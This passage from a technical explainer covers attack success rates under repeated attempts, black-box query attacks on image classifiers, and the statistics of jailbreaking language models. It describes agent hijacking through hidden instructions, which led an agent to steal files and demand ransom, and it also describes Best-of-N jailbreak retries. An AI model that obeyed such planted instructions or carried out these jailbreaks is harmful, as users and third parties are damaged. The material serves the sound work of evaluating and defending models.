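Suppose half of an attacker's goals have $p = 0.05$ and the other half have $p = 0.0001$. The average is 0.02505, so ASR@1 is about 2.5%. Someone who knows only this figure might put 0.025 into the formula for every goal. The table compares the resulting forecast with the true curve.

| Attempts per goal | True ASR@k | Forecast from a uniform $p$ |
|---|---|---|
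| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 22% |
| 100 | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 55% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 82% | almost 100% |

By 100 attempts, the attacker has achieved 99.4% of the easy goals and 1% of the hard ones. The uniform forecast is too high because it spreads the easy goals' vulnerability over all of them. Such a forecast is never too low. The failure probability $(1-p)^k$ curves upwards as a function of $p$, so a mixture of goals leaves at least as many failures as a uniform $p$ with the same average. The average wait differs even more, at 5,010 attempts for the mixture (20 for an easy goal and 10,000 for a hard one) and 40 for the uniform case.

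Someone who looked only at the true curve could easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that success had reached a ceiling, because the curve rises by less than five percentage points between 100 and 1,000 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the attacker has barely begun to achieve the hard goals, but achieves most of them by 10,000.

Image classifiers show the same pattern. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. The altered pictures look normal to a person, although the change can be large in any of the usual norms. They compared one random combination of rotation and shift, the worst of ten random combinations, and a grid search over 775 combinations. The table gives the share of test images that standard networks still classified correctly.

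| Test images | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 60.9% chance of being classified correctly after a random change, fewer than 1% would be classified correctly after every one of ten such changes. The actual figure was 20.1%. The same calculation for ImageNet gives 1%, but the actual figure was 47.8%, partly because the network misclassified a quarter of the images before any change. The researchers also counted how many grid points made the networks misclassify each image. The share was small for most images but a fifth or more for a significant minority.

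Random rotations and shifts worked far better than random pixel noise does, because a rotation and two shifts involve just three numbers instead of thousands. The changes that cause a wrong answer can therefore make up a sizeable share of all possible changes, and an attacker can find one by luck. Ten random tries lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy more than a 200-step gradient attack with full access to the model, which left it at 62.7%. The network's loss rises and falls many times as the picture turns, so an attacker who follows the gradient gets stuck on a minor peak.

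Adversarial training against pixel changes gave no protection against rotations and shifts. A network trained this way correctly classified 80.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but only 19.4% in the worst of ten rotations and shifts. Training on random rotations and shifts helped much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, raising worst-of-ten accuracy to 79.9% and 50.6% respectively. The best defence Engstrom and colleagues found combined training on the worst of ten changes with a majority vote over several transformed copies of each image. It raised accuracy against the full grid of rotations and shifts to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

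*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes repeated attacks on an AI agent, a language model that can carry out tasks such as sending email for its user. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker tries to take control of the agent by hiding instructions in something it will read. CAISI tested an agent that used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on single attempts and rose to 80% when CAISI attempted each attack 25 times.

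If every attack had the same success probability $p$ of 0.57 on each independent attempt, fewer than one in a billion would fail 25 times in a row. About a fifth did, so those attacks must have had a much lower chance of success, or their failures must have been correlated. Success rates also differed widely between tasks, and an average can hide that one of the most damaging tasks succeeded least often. New attacks that CAISI designed against this particular model, with help from the UK AI Security Institute, were more effective than repetition. On one group of tasks, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

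### How exponential decay becomes a power law

CAISI stopped at 25 attempts, while *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to 10,000 per request. *Jailbreaking* a language model means making it answer a request that it should refuse. The paper's method sends randomly altered versions of a harmful request until one gets a harmful answer, and it uses the model's answers only to decide when to stop. Within 10,000 attempts, it succeeded on 89% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

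Most of the variation came from the altered requests. Rounding errors can still make replies differ slightly at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next piece of text. Hughes and colleagues judged in a footnote that this contributed little to the attack's success.

The shape of the curve has held researchers' attention longer than the percentages. Over several orders of magnitude, it approximately followed

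$$-\log(\text{ASR@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the kind of input. When ASR@k is close to 100%, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share of goals the attacker has not yet achieved. This is a *power law*: each tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining share by the same factor, $10^b$. If $b$ is 0.3, the factor is 2, and an attacker who still has 40% of goals left after 100 attempts will have 20% left after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000.

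The formula for independent attempts predicts a much faster, exponential decline. For a goal with $p = 0.01$, the chance that the attacker has not yet succeeded is 37% after 100 attempts, 13% after 200 and 5% after 300. This chance shrinks by a constant factor of about 2.7 with each additional 100 attempts, rather than with each tenfold increase in attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tried to resolve this discrepancy in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (The title refers to an earlier paper that found a similar power law when language models repeatedly attempt mathematics problems.) They reanalysed the data of Hughes and colleagues, which covered 159 harmful requests from a test set called HarmBench, one request at a time. The failure rate for each request fell exponentially, and the power law appeared only when they averaged across requests.

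If $f(p)$ describes how the chances of success are distributed across goals, the share remaining after $k$ attempts is

$$1 - \text{ASR@}k = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$$

After $k$ attempts, the attacker has achieved nearly all the goals with $p$ well above $1/k$ and almost none of those with $p$ well below it. The remaining share is therefore roughly the share of goals with $p$ below $1/k$. Suppose that near zero the distribution has the form

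$$f(p) \approx C\,p^{\,b-1}, \qquad b > 0$$

The share of goals with $p$ below $1/k$ is then $(C/b)\,k^{-b}$, a power law with exponent $b$. The exact calculation gives $C\,\Gamma(b)$ in place of $C/b$, with the same exponent. Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a true power law in $k$ requires a distribution of this form near zero.

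In the simplest example, $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the goals. Here $b = 1$, and the share of goals still unmet after $k$ attempts is exactly $1/(k+1)$, or about 1% after 100 attempts. With $b = 0.3$, far more goals have $p$ near zero. The number with $p$ below 0.0001 is half the number with $p$ below 0.001, so each tenfold increase in attempts only halves the number of unmet goals.

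This explains why Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open model, departed from the pattern. Its remaining share fell faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no requests with extremely small $p$ to slow the fall in the average. After enough attempts, the average depends mainly on the hardest request, whose chance of having resisted every attempt falls exponentially.

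The exponent $b$ depends partly on the requests chosen for the test set, so the same model could have a different $b$ on a different set. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may appear partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and partly because researchers pay more attention to results with a striking pattern.

### Forecasting thousands of attempts from a hundred

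If the distribution of $p$ determines the curve, an evaluator can estimate that distribution from a modest number of attempts and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a method called SABER. It assumes that $p$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters:

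$$f(p) \propto p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

Near zero this has the form that produces a power law, with $\alpha$ as the exponent. For large $k$,

$$\text{ASR@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

A larger $\alpha$ means that the remaining goals fall faster. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

To use the method, an evaluator makes $n$ attempts at every goal, counts the successes for each, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most probable. The version that performed best then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only $\alpha$ to extend it:

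$$\text{ASR@}k \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If ASR@100 is 60% and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the attacker has failed on 40% of goals after 100 attempts. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies that share by $0.1^{0.3} \approx 0.5$, so the forecast for ASR@1000 is about 80%.

SABER treats a count of zero successes as compatible with many small values of $p$, as the rule of three does. A simpler method would estimate each goal's $p$ as successes divided by attempts and put the results into the formula for independent attempts. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts would then get an estimate of exactly zero, and its predicted chance of success would stay at zero no matter how many more attempts were made. The overall forecast could therefore never exceed the share of goals achieved at least once in the original attempts, however large $k$ became.

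Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two target models and two automated judges to decide whether a reply was harmful. SABER's forecasts of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The table shows the results for one target, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and one judge.

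| Attack | Measured ASR@1000 | Simpler forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text added by a trained model | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random changes to the text | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Rewording by a reasoning model | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

On a single attempt, random changes were less successful against this target than text from the trained model. By 15 attempts they were more successful, and at 1,000 the gap was large. An evaluator who ranks attacks by their success rate on one attempt (ASR@1) can therefore misidentify the main threat, and in this case would have underestimated random changes, which need less skill.

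The forecasts hold only for the combination of goals, attack, model and judge that produced the data. Their average error also grows when there are fewer goals, from 2.1 points with 80 goals to 2.9 points with 40.

A more basic problem is that a Beta distribution puts no weight on $p = 0$, so SABER always forecasts that ASR@k will eventually reach 100%. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that a large share of goals never succeeded in 100 attempts, and it adds a separate group of goals with $p$ fixed at zero. Even this didn't describe the data well, because some goals succeeded on nearly every attempt while a long tail of others rarely did. A run of 100 failures also can't show whether a goal is impossible or merely has a $p$ of 0.001. If a fifth of goals appear impossible, the model with the zero group levels off at 80% while SABER continues towards 100%, and both may fit the data up to 100 attempts.

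Biroli disputes the fixed exponent. He ran 10,000-attempt attacks on two small open models, adding random noise to the models' internal representation of each request. The exponent rose steadily, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. He attributes this to the logarithm of $p$ roughly following a bell curve across requests, which makes extremely hard requests rarer than a Beta distribution implies. When he fitted both distributions to the first 100 attempts and extended them to 10,000, the Beta forecast of the share of requests on which every attempt had failed was typically off by a factor of 1.7 for one target and nearly 2 for the other. His own forecast was off by a factor of 1.2.

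If the exponent rises with $k$, a forecast that holds it constant will tend to underestimate the attacker's success. Nine of SABER's twelve forecasts of ASR@1000 were too low, mostly by less than three points. An operator should probably expect the true rate to be slightly higher than such a forecast.

The judge can inflate the measured success rate, because every extra attempt gives it another chance to misclassify a harmless reply as harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed on 100% of goals when the check only looked for refusal phrases, but on 50% with a more careful judge.

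### Combining retries with a stronger attack

The power law describes retries that leave some goals almost untouched. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, asked what happens when the attacker also adds a crafted piece of text that makes the model more likely to comply. They propose a more general formula for the goals that remain:

$$1 - \text{ASR@}k \approx C\,k^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu k}$$

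The first factor after the constant is the power law, and the second is an exponential decline. The hardest goals determine $\mu$. If there are goals with $p$ arbitrarily close to zero, $\mu$ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the hardest goals have some minimum chance $p_{\min}$, then $\mu = -\log(1-p_{\min})$, which is close to $p_{\min}$ when that chance is small. The exponent $\nu$ is smaller when more goals are almost as hard as the hardest.

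The exponential factor starts to dominate at around $1/\mu$ attempts. With a minimum chance of 0.0001, the probability that every attempt fails would fall roughly as a power law for the first several thousand attempts, then much faster. With a minimum chance of 0.1, the faster decline would begin almost immediately.

Halder and colleagues tested open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, using two published methods for generating the attack text. For Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest, most requests had almost no chance of success without the added text. With it, even the hardest requests had about a one-in-ten chance per reply, and at that rate only about 0.5% of them would still fail after 50 attempts. The curve for a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law under attack. They conclude that the shape of the curve depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's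 safety training.

Persistence is therefore much more effective when combined with a capable attack. An attacker who only retries achieves the easy goals and then makes slower progress. If the added text gives every goal a reasonable chance of success, a few dozen retries can achieve the harder ones too.

Biroli suggests that the exponential decline may simply reflect the finite size of the test set. Once the attacker has achieved every goal except the hardest, the remaining share depends on that goal alone and falls exponentially, however difficulty is distributed in the wider population of goals. When he drew random subsets of his 400 requests, smaller subsets switched to an exponential decline earlier, as this explanation predicts. The number of attempts before the switch also depended heavily on the judge. For one model, it was about 100 with a lenient judge and about 20,000, estimated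 from his fitted curve, with a stricter one.

His experiments used random noise rather than crafted attack text, so they don't show that Halder and colleagues are wrong about their own data. On both accounts, a stronger attack raises the chance of success on the hardest goals in the test and makes the exponential decline start earlier. Their predictions differ for untested goals. If the attack text gives every goal a minimum chance of success, an attack on a new goal will probably succeed within a similar number of attempts. If the minimum only reflects the hardest of a few hundred examples, a larger set would contain goals that take many more attempts.

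## Searching with the classifier's scores

An attacker who sees the classifier's scores can turn random retries into a search. In the linear example with the cat picture, a random change to every pixel typically moved the score from 1 to about 0.996 or 1.004. The attacker can keep a change that lowers the score, discard one that raises it, and start the next attempt from 0.996.

### The margin loss

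Most image classifiers give every class a score and answer with the class that scores highest. To search, the attacker needs a single number for how close a picture is to a wrong answer. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use the *margin loss*, which is the score of the true class minus the best score among the other classes:

$$L(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)$$

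Here $f_k(x)$ is the score for class $k$ and $y$ is the true class. If a cat picture scores 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox", the margin is 0.50. When the margin falls below zero, another class scores higher than "cat" and the classifier answers wrongly. Lowering the margin suits an *untargeted* attack, in which any wrong answer will do. A *targeted* attack needs one particular wrong answer, so the attacker tries to raise that class's score above all the others, which usually takes more queries.

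Suppose, for example, that the margin is a weighted sum of four features with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −1.5), plus a constant. The input starts with a margin of 1.0, and the attacker, who doesn't know the weights, may move each feature by up to 0.25. The attacker adds 0.25 to each feature in turn, checking the margin after each change. If the margin hasn't fallen, the attacker subtracts 0.25 instead.

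| Feature | Hidden weight | Margin after adding 0.25 | Margin after subtracting 0.25 | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.25 | not tried | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 | not tried | −0.25 |

After one query to read the starting margin, the search takes six trial queries. It would take at most eight trial queries, since each feature needs at most two. The margin drops by a total of 0.25 × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 1.25, the most that an attacker who knew all the weights could achieve.

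An attacker who instead picks a random direction for all four features at once has 16 combinations to choose from, and only one brings the margin below zero. That takes 16 attempts on average, which isn't much worse than six. But with 20 features, all of which had to move the right way, the search would need at most 40 trial queries, while the random attacker would need about a million.

Each feature in this example has a separate effect, but in a deep network the effects interact, so a change that lowered the loss early on may no longer help later. Attacks on real networks therefore differ mostly in which changes the attacker tries and how much the attacker learns from each response.

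### Estimating the gradient

One approach is to reconstruct the gradient from the scores and then proceed as a white-box attacker would. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this for image networks. The name is short for zeroth order optimization, which means optimization that uses a function's values but not its derivatives. For each pixel value $i$, the attacker queries two copies of the picture, one with that value raised by a tiny amount $h$ and one with it lowered by $h$:

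$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ stands for a change of 1 in value $i$ alone. In the four-feature example, this formula returns the hidden weights exactly. With $h = 0.0001$, the value Chen and colleagues used, the two margins for the first feature differ by 0.0004, and dividing by 0.0002 gives 2. (An ordinary 8-bit image can't store a brightness change smaller than about 0.004, so steps this fine suit a research model that accepts unrounded numbers.)

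Pictures for Inception-v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, have 268,203 values, so estimating one complete gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore picked 128 values at a time at random, measured their slopes and changed them straight away, without waiting for the rest of the gradient. They also began with a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels, stretched to fit the picture, and moved to a finer one when progress stalled. At the finer stage they used more of their queries on regions where earlier changes had been large, such as the area around the main object.

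They also found it essential to take logarithms of the class probabilities before computing the margin. A well-trained network may give the true class a probability of 0.9999 and the runner-up 0.0001. If a change doubles the runner-up's probability at the true class's expense, the plain margin falls only from 0.9998 to 0.9996, while the logarithmic margin falls from 9.2 to 8.5. Both margins reach zero at the same point, but the logarithmic one makes early progress much easier to see. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) measured the effect on their own attack, which needed 107 queries on average with the logarithm and 579 without.

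Measuring pixels one by one is slow because a single pixel hardly affects the score. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all of them at once, using a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). It works like this:

1. Draw a random number from a bell curve for every pixel value. Call the whole list $u$.
2. Query the picture with $\sigma u$ added and again with $\sigma u$ subtracted, where $\sigma$ is small.
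3. Multiply $u$ by the difference between the two losses.
4. Repeat with fresh random numbers until there are $n$ pairs, and average the results.

This gives the estimate

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

The attacker then runs projected gradient descent (PGD) with this estimate in place of the true gradient, making a new estimate before every step.

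A linear classifier with weights $w$ shows why the average points in the right direction. The difference between the two losses is $2\sigma (w \cdot u)$, so each pair contributes $(w \cdot u)\,u$. The entries of $u$ are independent, so over many pairs the products of different entries cancel and only each entry's product with itself remains, which leaves $w$.

The estimate is very noisy with few pairs but still useful. In the linear cat example, with 150,528 weights of size 0.001 and an ε of 0.01, an attacker who has used 50 pairs, or 100 queries, has the right sign for only about 50.7% of the values. Changing every value by ε in the estimated direction still lowers the score by about 0.022. If the attacker instead uses the 100 queries to test one value at a time, they learn 50 weights exactly and can lower the score by 0.0005.

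NES loses its advantage if the attacker needs most of the signs. To bring the cat's score from 1 down to 0 in this way, NES would need roughly 280,000 queries for a single large estimate, while measuring pixels one by one would need about 200,000. So NES is efficient because a rough estimate is usually enough, presumably since most real pictures lie closer to a decision boundary than this artificial one.

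Ilyas and colleagues tested it with targeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, randomly chosen target classes and an ε of 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm. With a limit of one million queries, they succeeded on 99.2% of the pictures, using a median of 11,550 queries. They report that earlier targeted attacks on such networks needed millions of queries.

The researchers also tried the attack when they could see only the top class and its score. An attacker who starts from the original picture then can't see the target class's score, so they started from a picture that already belonged to the target class. They moved it towards the original in small steps, and between steps raised the target's score enough to keep it on top. This succeeded on 93.6% of pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as when every score was visible.

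### Keeping whatever lowers the loss

The search in the four-feature example tried a change, queried the classifier, and kept the change if the loss fell, without estimating a gradient. Attacks that do this with random changes are called *random search*. Unlike an unguided retry, each new attempt starts from the best picture found so far.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes SimBA, which is about as simple as this kind of search can be. The attacker picks a direction at random from a fixed list, adds a step in that direction, and checks whether the probability of the true class has fallen. If it hasn't, the attacker subtracts the step instead, and if that also fails, moves on to the next direction. This takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update on average, about the same as in the hand-worked example, which used six queries for four features, or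 1.5 per feature.

The attacker uses each direction only once, and the directions are all at right angles to one another, so no step can undo or reinforce another. After $T$ accepted steps of length $s$, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is therefore exactly $s\sqrt{T}$. With the step length of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, the norm is 2 after 100 accepted steps and 4 after 400.

The list of directions matters more than anything else in the method. In the simplest list, each direction is one colour of one pixel. On an ImageNet network, either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the true class's probability for 73% of these single-pixel directions and 98% of smooth wave patterns spread over the whole picture. In untargeted attacks, the wave patterns cut the median number of queries from 944 to 582, and one picture needed only 36. But in targeted attacks they failed on a few percent of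 pictures even after 60,000 queries, while single pixels eventually worked on all of them. A shorter list of good directions is faster to search, but it may not contain a solution for some pictures.

Andriushchenko and colleagues designed Square Attack for a fixed perturbation budget. In the ℓ∞ version, the attacker first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour in each stripe up or down by the full ε. The search then repeats these steps:

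1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each colour, choose at random whether to push all the values in the square up or down, by the full ε from the original picture.
3. Query the classifier, and keep the new square if the margin loss has fallen.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With 10,000 queries available, the search halves each square's area after 10 queries, again after 50, and then six more times, the last after 8,000. On a 224 × 224 picture, squares that each cover 5% of it at the start shrink from 50 pixels on a side to 3.

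Square Attack keeps every value of the perturbation at the edge of the budget because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually lie there, and for a linear classifier the best one always does. It makes changes in squares because convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time, process a picture through small filters that each cover a patch of neighbouring pixels. If all the pixels in a patch change together, their effects on a filter can add up, whereas independent changes mostly cancel out. On ImageNet, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack of its kind.

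Random search can also succeed where gradients mislead. Some defences leave a network's errors in place but make its gradient useless near the original picture, which researchers call gradient masking. This defeats an attacker who follows the gradient but doesn't affect one who only compares losses. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that their attack sometimes beat white-box attacks for this kind of reason. But random search can also get stuck. Their convergence proof for smooth functions shows only that the search will approach a point where the function is nearly flat, and the classifier may still give the right answer there.

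Running such a search takes little skill. SimBA fits in fewer than 20 lines of code and has two settings, the list of directions and the step size. Both groups published their programs, so an attacker needs only a picture, access to the scores and enough queries.

### How many queries it takes

Newer attacks are designed to get more information from each answer. Krone and colleagues call theirs RIBA. It stores every perturbation it has tried, together with the resulting loss, whereas Square Attack keeps no record of the squares it rejects. RIBA uses these records to train a small network, the predictor, to estimate how good a new perturbation will be. A second component, the proposer, learns to generate perturbations that the predictor rates highly. For each query, the program updates the predictor 40 times and the proposer 120 times on the attacker's own computer. The attacker thus uses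 more computing time, which is cheap, to save queries, which may be expensive or limited.

The researchers compared the three attacks in the untargeted setting, with an ℓ∞ budget and a limit of 10,000 queries per picture. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries across successful attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet, Inception-v3, ε = 0.05 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16, ε = 0.05 |
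|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81%; 233 / 116 | 84.8%; 1,567 / 1,021 | 80.4%; 1,154 / 690 |
| Square Attack | 100%; 147 / 67 | 99.6%; 221 / 31 | 99.9%; 204 / 102 |
| RIBA | 100%; 107 / 50 | 99.2%; 239 / 66 | 100%; 311 / 79 |

On CIFAR-10, RIBA was ahead of Square Attack at every query limit the researchers checked. On ImageNet, the order depends on the network. Square Attack fooled Inception-v3 on half of the pictures within 31 queries, largely because its opening stripes exploit a weakness of convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, a newer design that is less vulnerable to them, and Square Attack's median there was 102 queries.

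Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries for its image-labelling service in 2019, according to Guo and colleagues. At that rate, one complete ZOO gradient on Inception-v3 would have cost about $800, and 147 queries 22 cents.

An operator may limit the number of calls instead of the number of pictures. Since RIBA can make each proposal without the classifier's answer to the previous one, an attacker can send several in one call. Krone and colleagues needed 107 calls with one picture per call, 24 with eight and 13 with 64. The total number of pictures rose from 107 to roughly 190 with eight per call and 830 with 64.

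Query counts from different papers are hard to compare. Javeri and colleagues also ran Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and report a mean of 112 queries, while Krone and colleagues report 147. But Javeri's group allowed an ε of 0.05 instead of about 0.031 and stopped at 1,000 queries. The settings used for a baseline attack can matter as much. When Guo and colleagues reran NES on an ImageNet network, it averaged 28,174 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,614 for targeted ones. Untargeted attacks are easier, so the default NES settings they used probably didn't suit that task, and SimBA's average of 1,665 looks better than it should.

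All of these attacks except SimBA with single pixels spread faint changes across the picture. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, change only a small part of it, but without limiting how much each pixel changes. Their attack paints thin coloured rectangles that look like scratches. In its first phase the attacker tries 25 random strokes, keeps the best one, and repeats. Once the strokes cover about 2% of the picture, the attacker stops adding and starts refining. This means removing one stroke at a time, trying 25 replacements, and switching if one of them lowers the true class's probability further. With strokes of 24 × 2 pixels, 2% of a 224 × 224 picture is about 21 strokes if none overlap. (The limit is approximate, because the program switches phases when the average coverage of a whole batch of pictures reaches it.)

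Refining helps most when coverage is low. With slightly shorter strokes and 1% coverage, it raised the success rate on an ordinary ResNet-50 from 64.0% to 84.6%. At 2% coverage, it raised the rate from 95.6% to 99.4%.

### Averages that leave out failures

Gupta and colleagues also ran IMPACT and Patch-RS, two earlier attacks that place visible patches on a picture, on the same hardware and with the same 10,000-query limit. They count each failed attack as 10,000 queries. The fourth column of the table again excludes the failures and is calculated from the second and third columns.

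| Attack on ResNet-50, about 2% of pixels | Success | Mean queries, failures counted as 10,000 | Mean queries, successes only | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | about 650 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | about 440 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | about 860 | 0.77 |

STROKE has the lowest average number of queries if failures count, and IMPACT has the lowest if they don't. Both averages are correct, but an average over successes favours an attack that fails on hard pictures, because it leaves out the pictures that would have taken the most queries. The clearest difference between the two attacks is in running time, with STROKE about 100 times faster.

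The distortion can be much larger in tests of a defence. Javeri and colleagues protected their CIFAR-10 network by altering the scores it returned. Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries fell from 99.38% to 30.71%, but the mean number of queries per success also fell, from 112 to 11. The defence had stopped all but the quickest attacks, so the second pair of numbers alone would make the attack look ten times easier. If each failure counts as 1,000 queries, the mean rises from about 118 to about 696.

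Even that correction understates the difficulty, since an attack that fails within 1,000 queries might also fail within 100,000. The result also depends on the query limit. If the limit had been 10,000 and no further attacks had succeeded, the same calculation would give about 6,900. Reporting the success rate at several query limits, which is ASR@k applied to a guided search, avoids the problem.

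Averages also don't show how unevenly the queries are spread across pictures. Against Inception-v3, Square Attack needed a median of 31 queries and a mean of 221. On the hardest 5% of pictures it averaged 2,779, so those pictures accounted for roughly three-fifths of all its queries. RIBA averaged 2,069 on the 5% that were hardest for it. An attacker who can choose among many pictures would do better with Square Attack on this network, while one who needs a particular, difficult picture might prefer RIBA.

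### Ordinary networks and hardened ones

Almost all of the figures so far come from networks not trained to resist attack. Krone and colleagues also tried RIBA on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, again with an ε of 8/255 and up to 10,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 18% of 100 pictures, compared with 100% on the ordinary ResNet-18. The successes took 1,117 queries on average, about ten times as many as before.

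More queries probably wouldn't have changed this much. PGD, a strong attack that uses the gradient, also succeeded on 18% with full access to the same network and 10,000 steps. Most of the remaining pictures may have no adversarial example within the budget. With only 100 pictures, the 18% figure is uncertain by several points, but it agrees with the leaderboard tests, in which attacks reversed about a fifth of the best networks' correct answers.

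An ordinary network is easier to attack because nearly every picture has adversarial examples within the budget, and enough of them that a crude search soon finds one. Adversarial training removes many of these examples, but only for the kind of change it covers. STROKE succeeded on every picture against two ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained with small ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. It needed 381 and 243 queries on average, fewer than the 796 it needed on the ordinary version.

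PatchGuard, a defence built for the right kind of change, did better. It limits how much any small region of a picture can influence the answer, and it reduced STROKE's success rate to 55.2%. The mean was 4,817 queries, but nearly all of that comes from failed attacks, which were counted at the 10,000-query limit. Successful attacks averaged only about 610 queries. The pictures seem to have split into a group on which the attack still succeeded quickly and a group on which it failed even after 10,000 queries.

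Research set-ups help the attacker in other ways. The model usually returns exact probabilities for every class, whereas an operator can hide or alter them. It also receives the attacker's pixels exactly as computed, whereas a camera would alter them. When Gupta and colleagues photographed their altered pictures with a phone from 20 centimetres away, STROKE's success rate against ResNet-50 fell from 99% to 46%.

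## Searching when only the decision is visible

When a random change lowers the cat picture's score from 1 to 0.996, an attacker who sees only the label still gets "cat" and learns almost nothing.

How much an attacker learns from a yes-or-no answer depends on how predictable the answer was. If the two answers have probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, the average information in one answer, measured in bits, is

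$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The expected information from an answer is 1 bit if the two answers are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if one of them has a 1% chance. For the random change to the cat picture, the chance of "dog" was below one in $10^{14{,}000}$, so the answer gives practically no information. For a picture on the decision boundary, a small random change produces "cat" or "dog" about equally often, so each answer gives nearly 1 bit. That is why label-only attacks have to restrict their search to a narrow region around the boundary, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out.

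### Finding the boundary by halving

To reach the boundary, the attacker needs two inputs that get different answers, such as the cat picture and any picture of a dog. Blending them in different proportions gives a series of pictures from one to the other, and the answer changes somewhere along the way. Suppose it changes when the blend is 30% dog. The attacker doesn't know this, so they search for the point by always querying the middle of the remaining range.

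| Query | Share of dog picture | Answer | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | dog | 0% and 50% |
| 2 | 25% | cat | 25% and 50% |
| 3 | 37.5% | dog | 25% and 37.5% |
| 4 | 31.25% | dog | 25% and 31.25% |
| 5 | 28.125% | cat | 28.125% and 31.25% |

This is binary search. Each query halves the range, so ten queries locate the boundary to within 1/1,024 of the starting distance, and twenty to within about a millionth. An attacker who moved along the line in equal steps might need 1,023 queries to match the precision of ten binary search queries. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one of the crossings.

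### What Lowd and Meek proved

Lowd and Meek used this kind of search in 2005 to work out how many queries an outsider needs to evade a linear classifier. Their attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts. The attacker also has an ideal input $x^a$, such as the most persuasive version of a sales message, and pays a cost for every departure from it:

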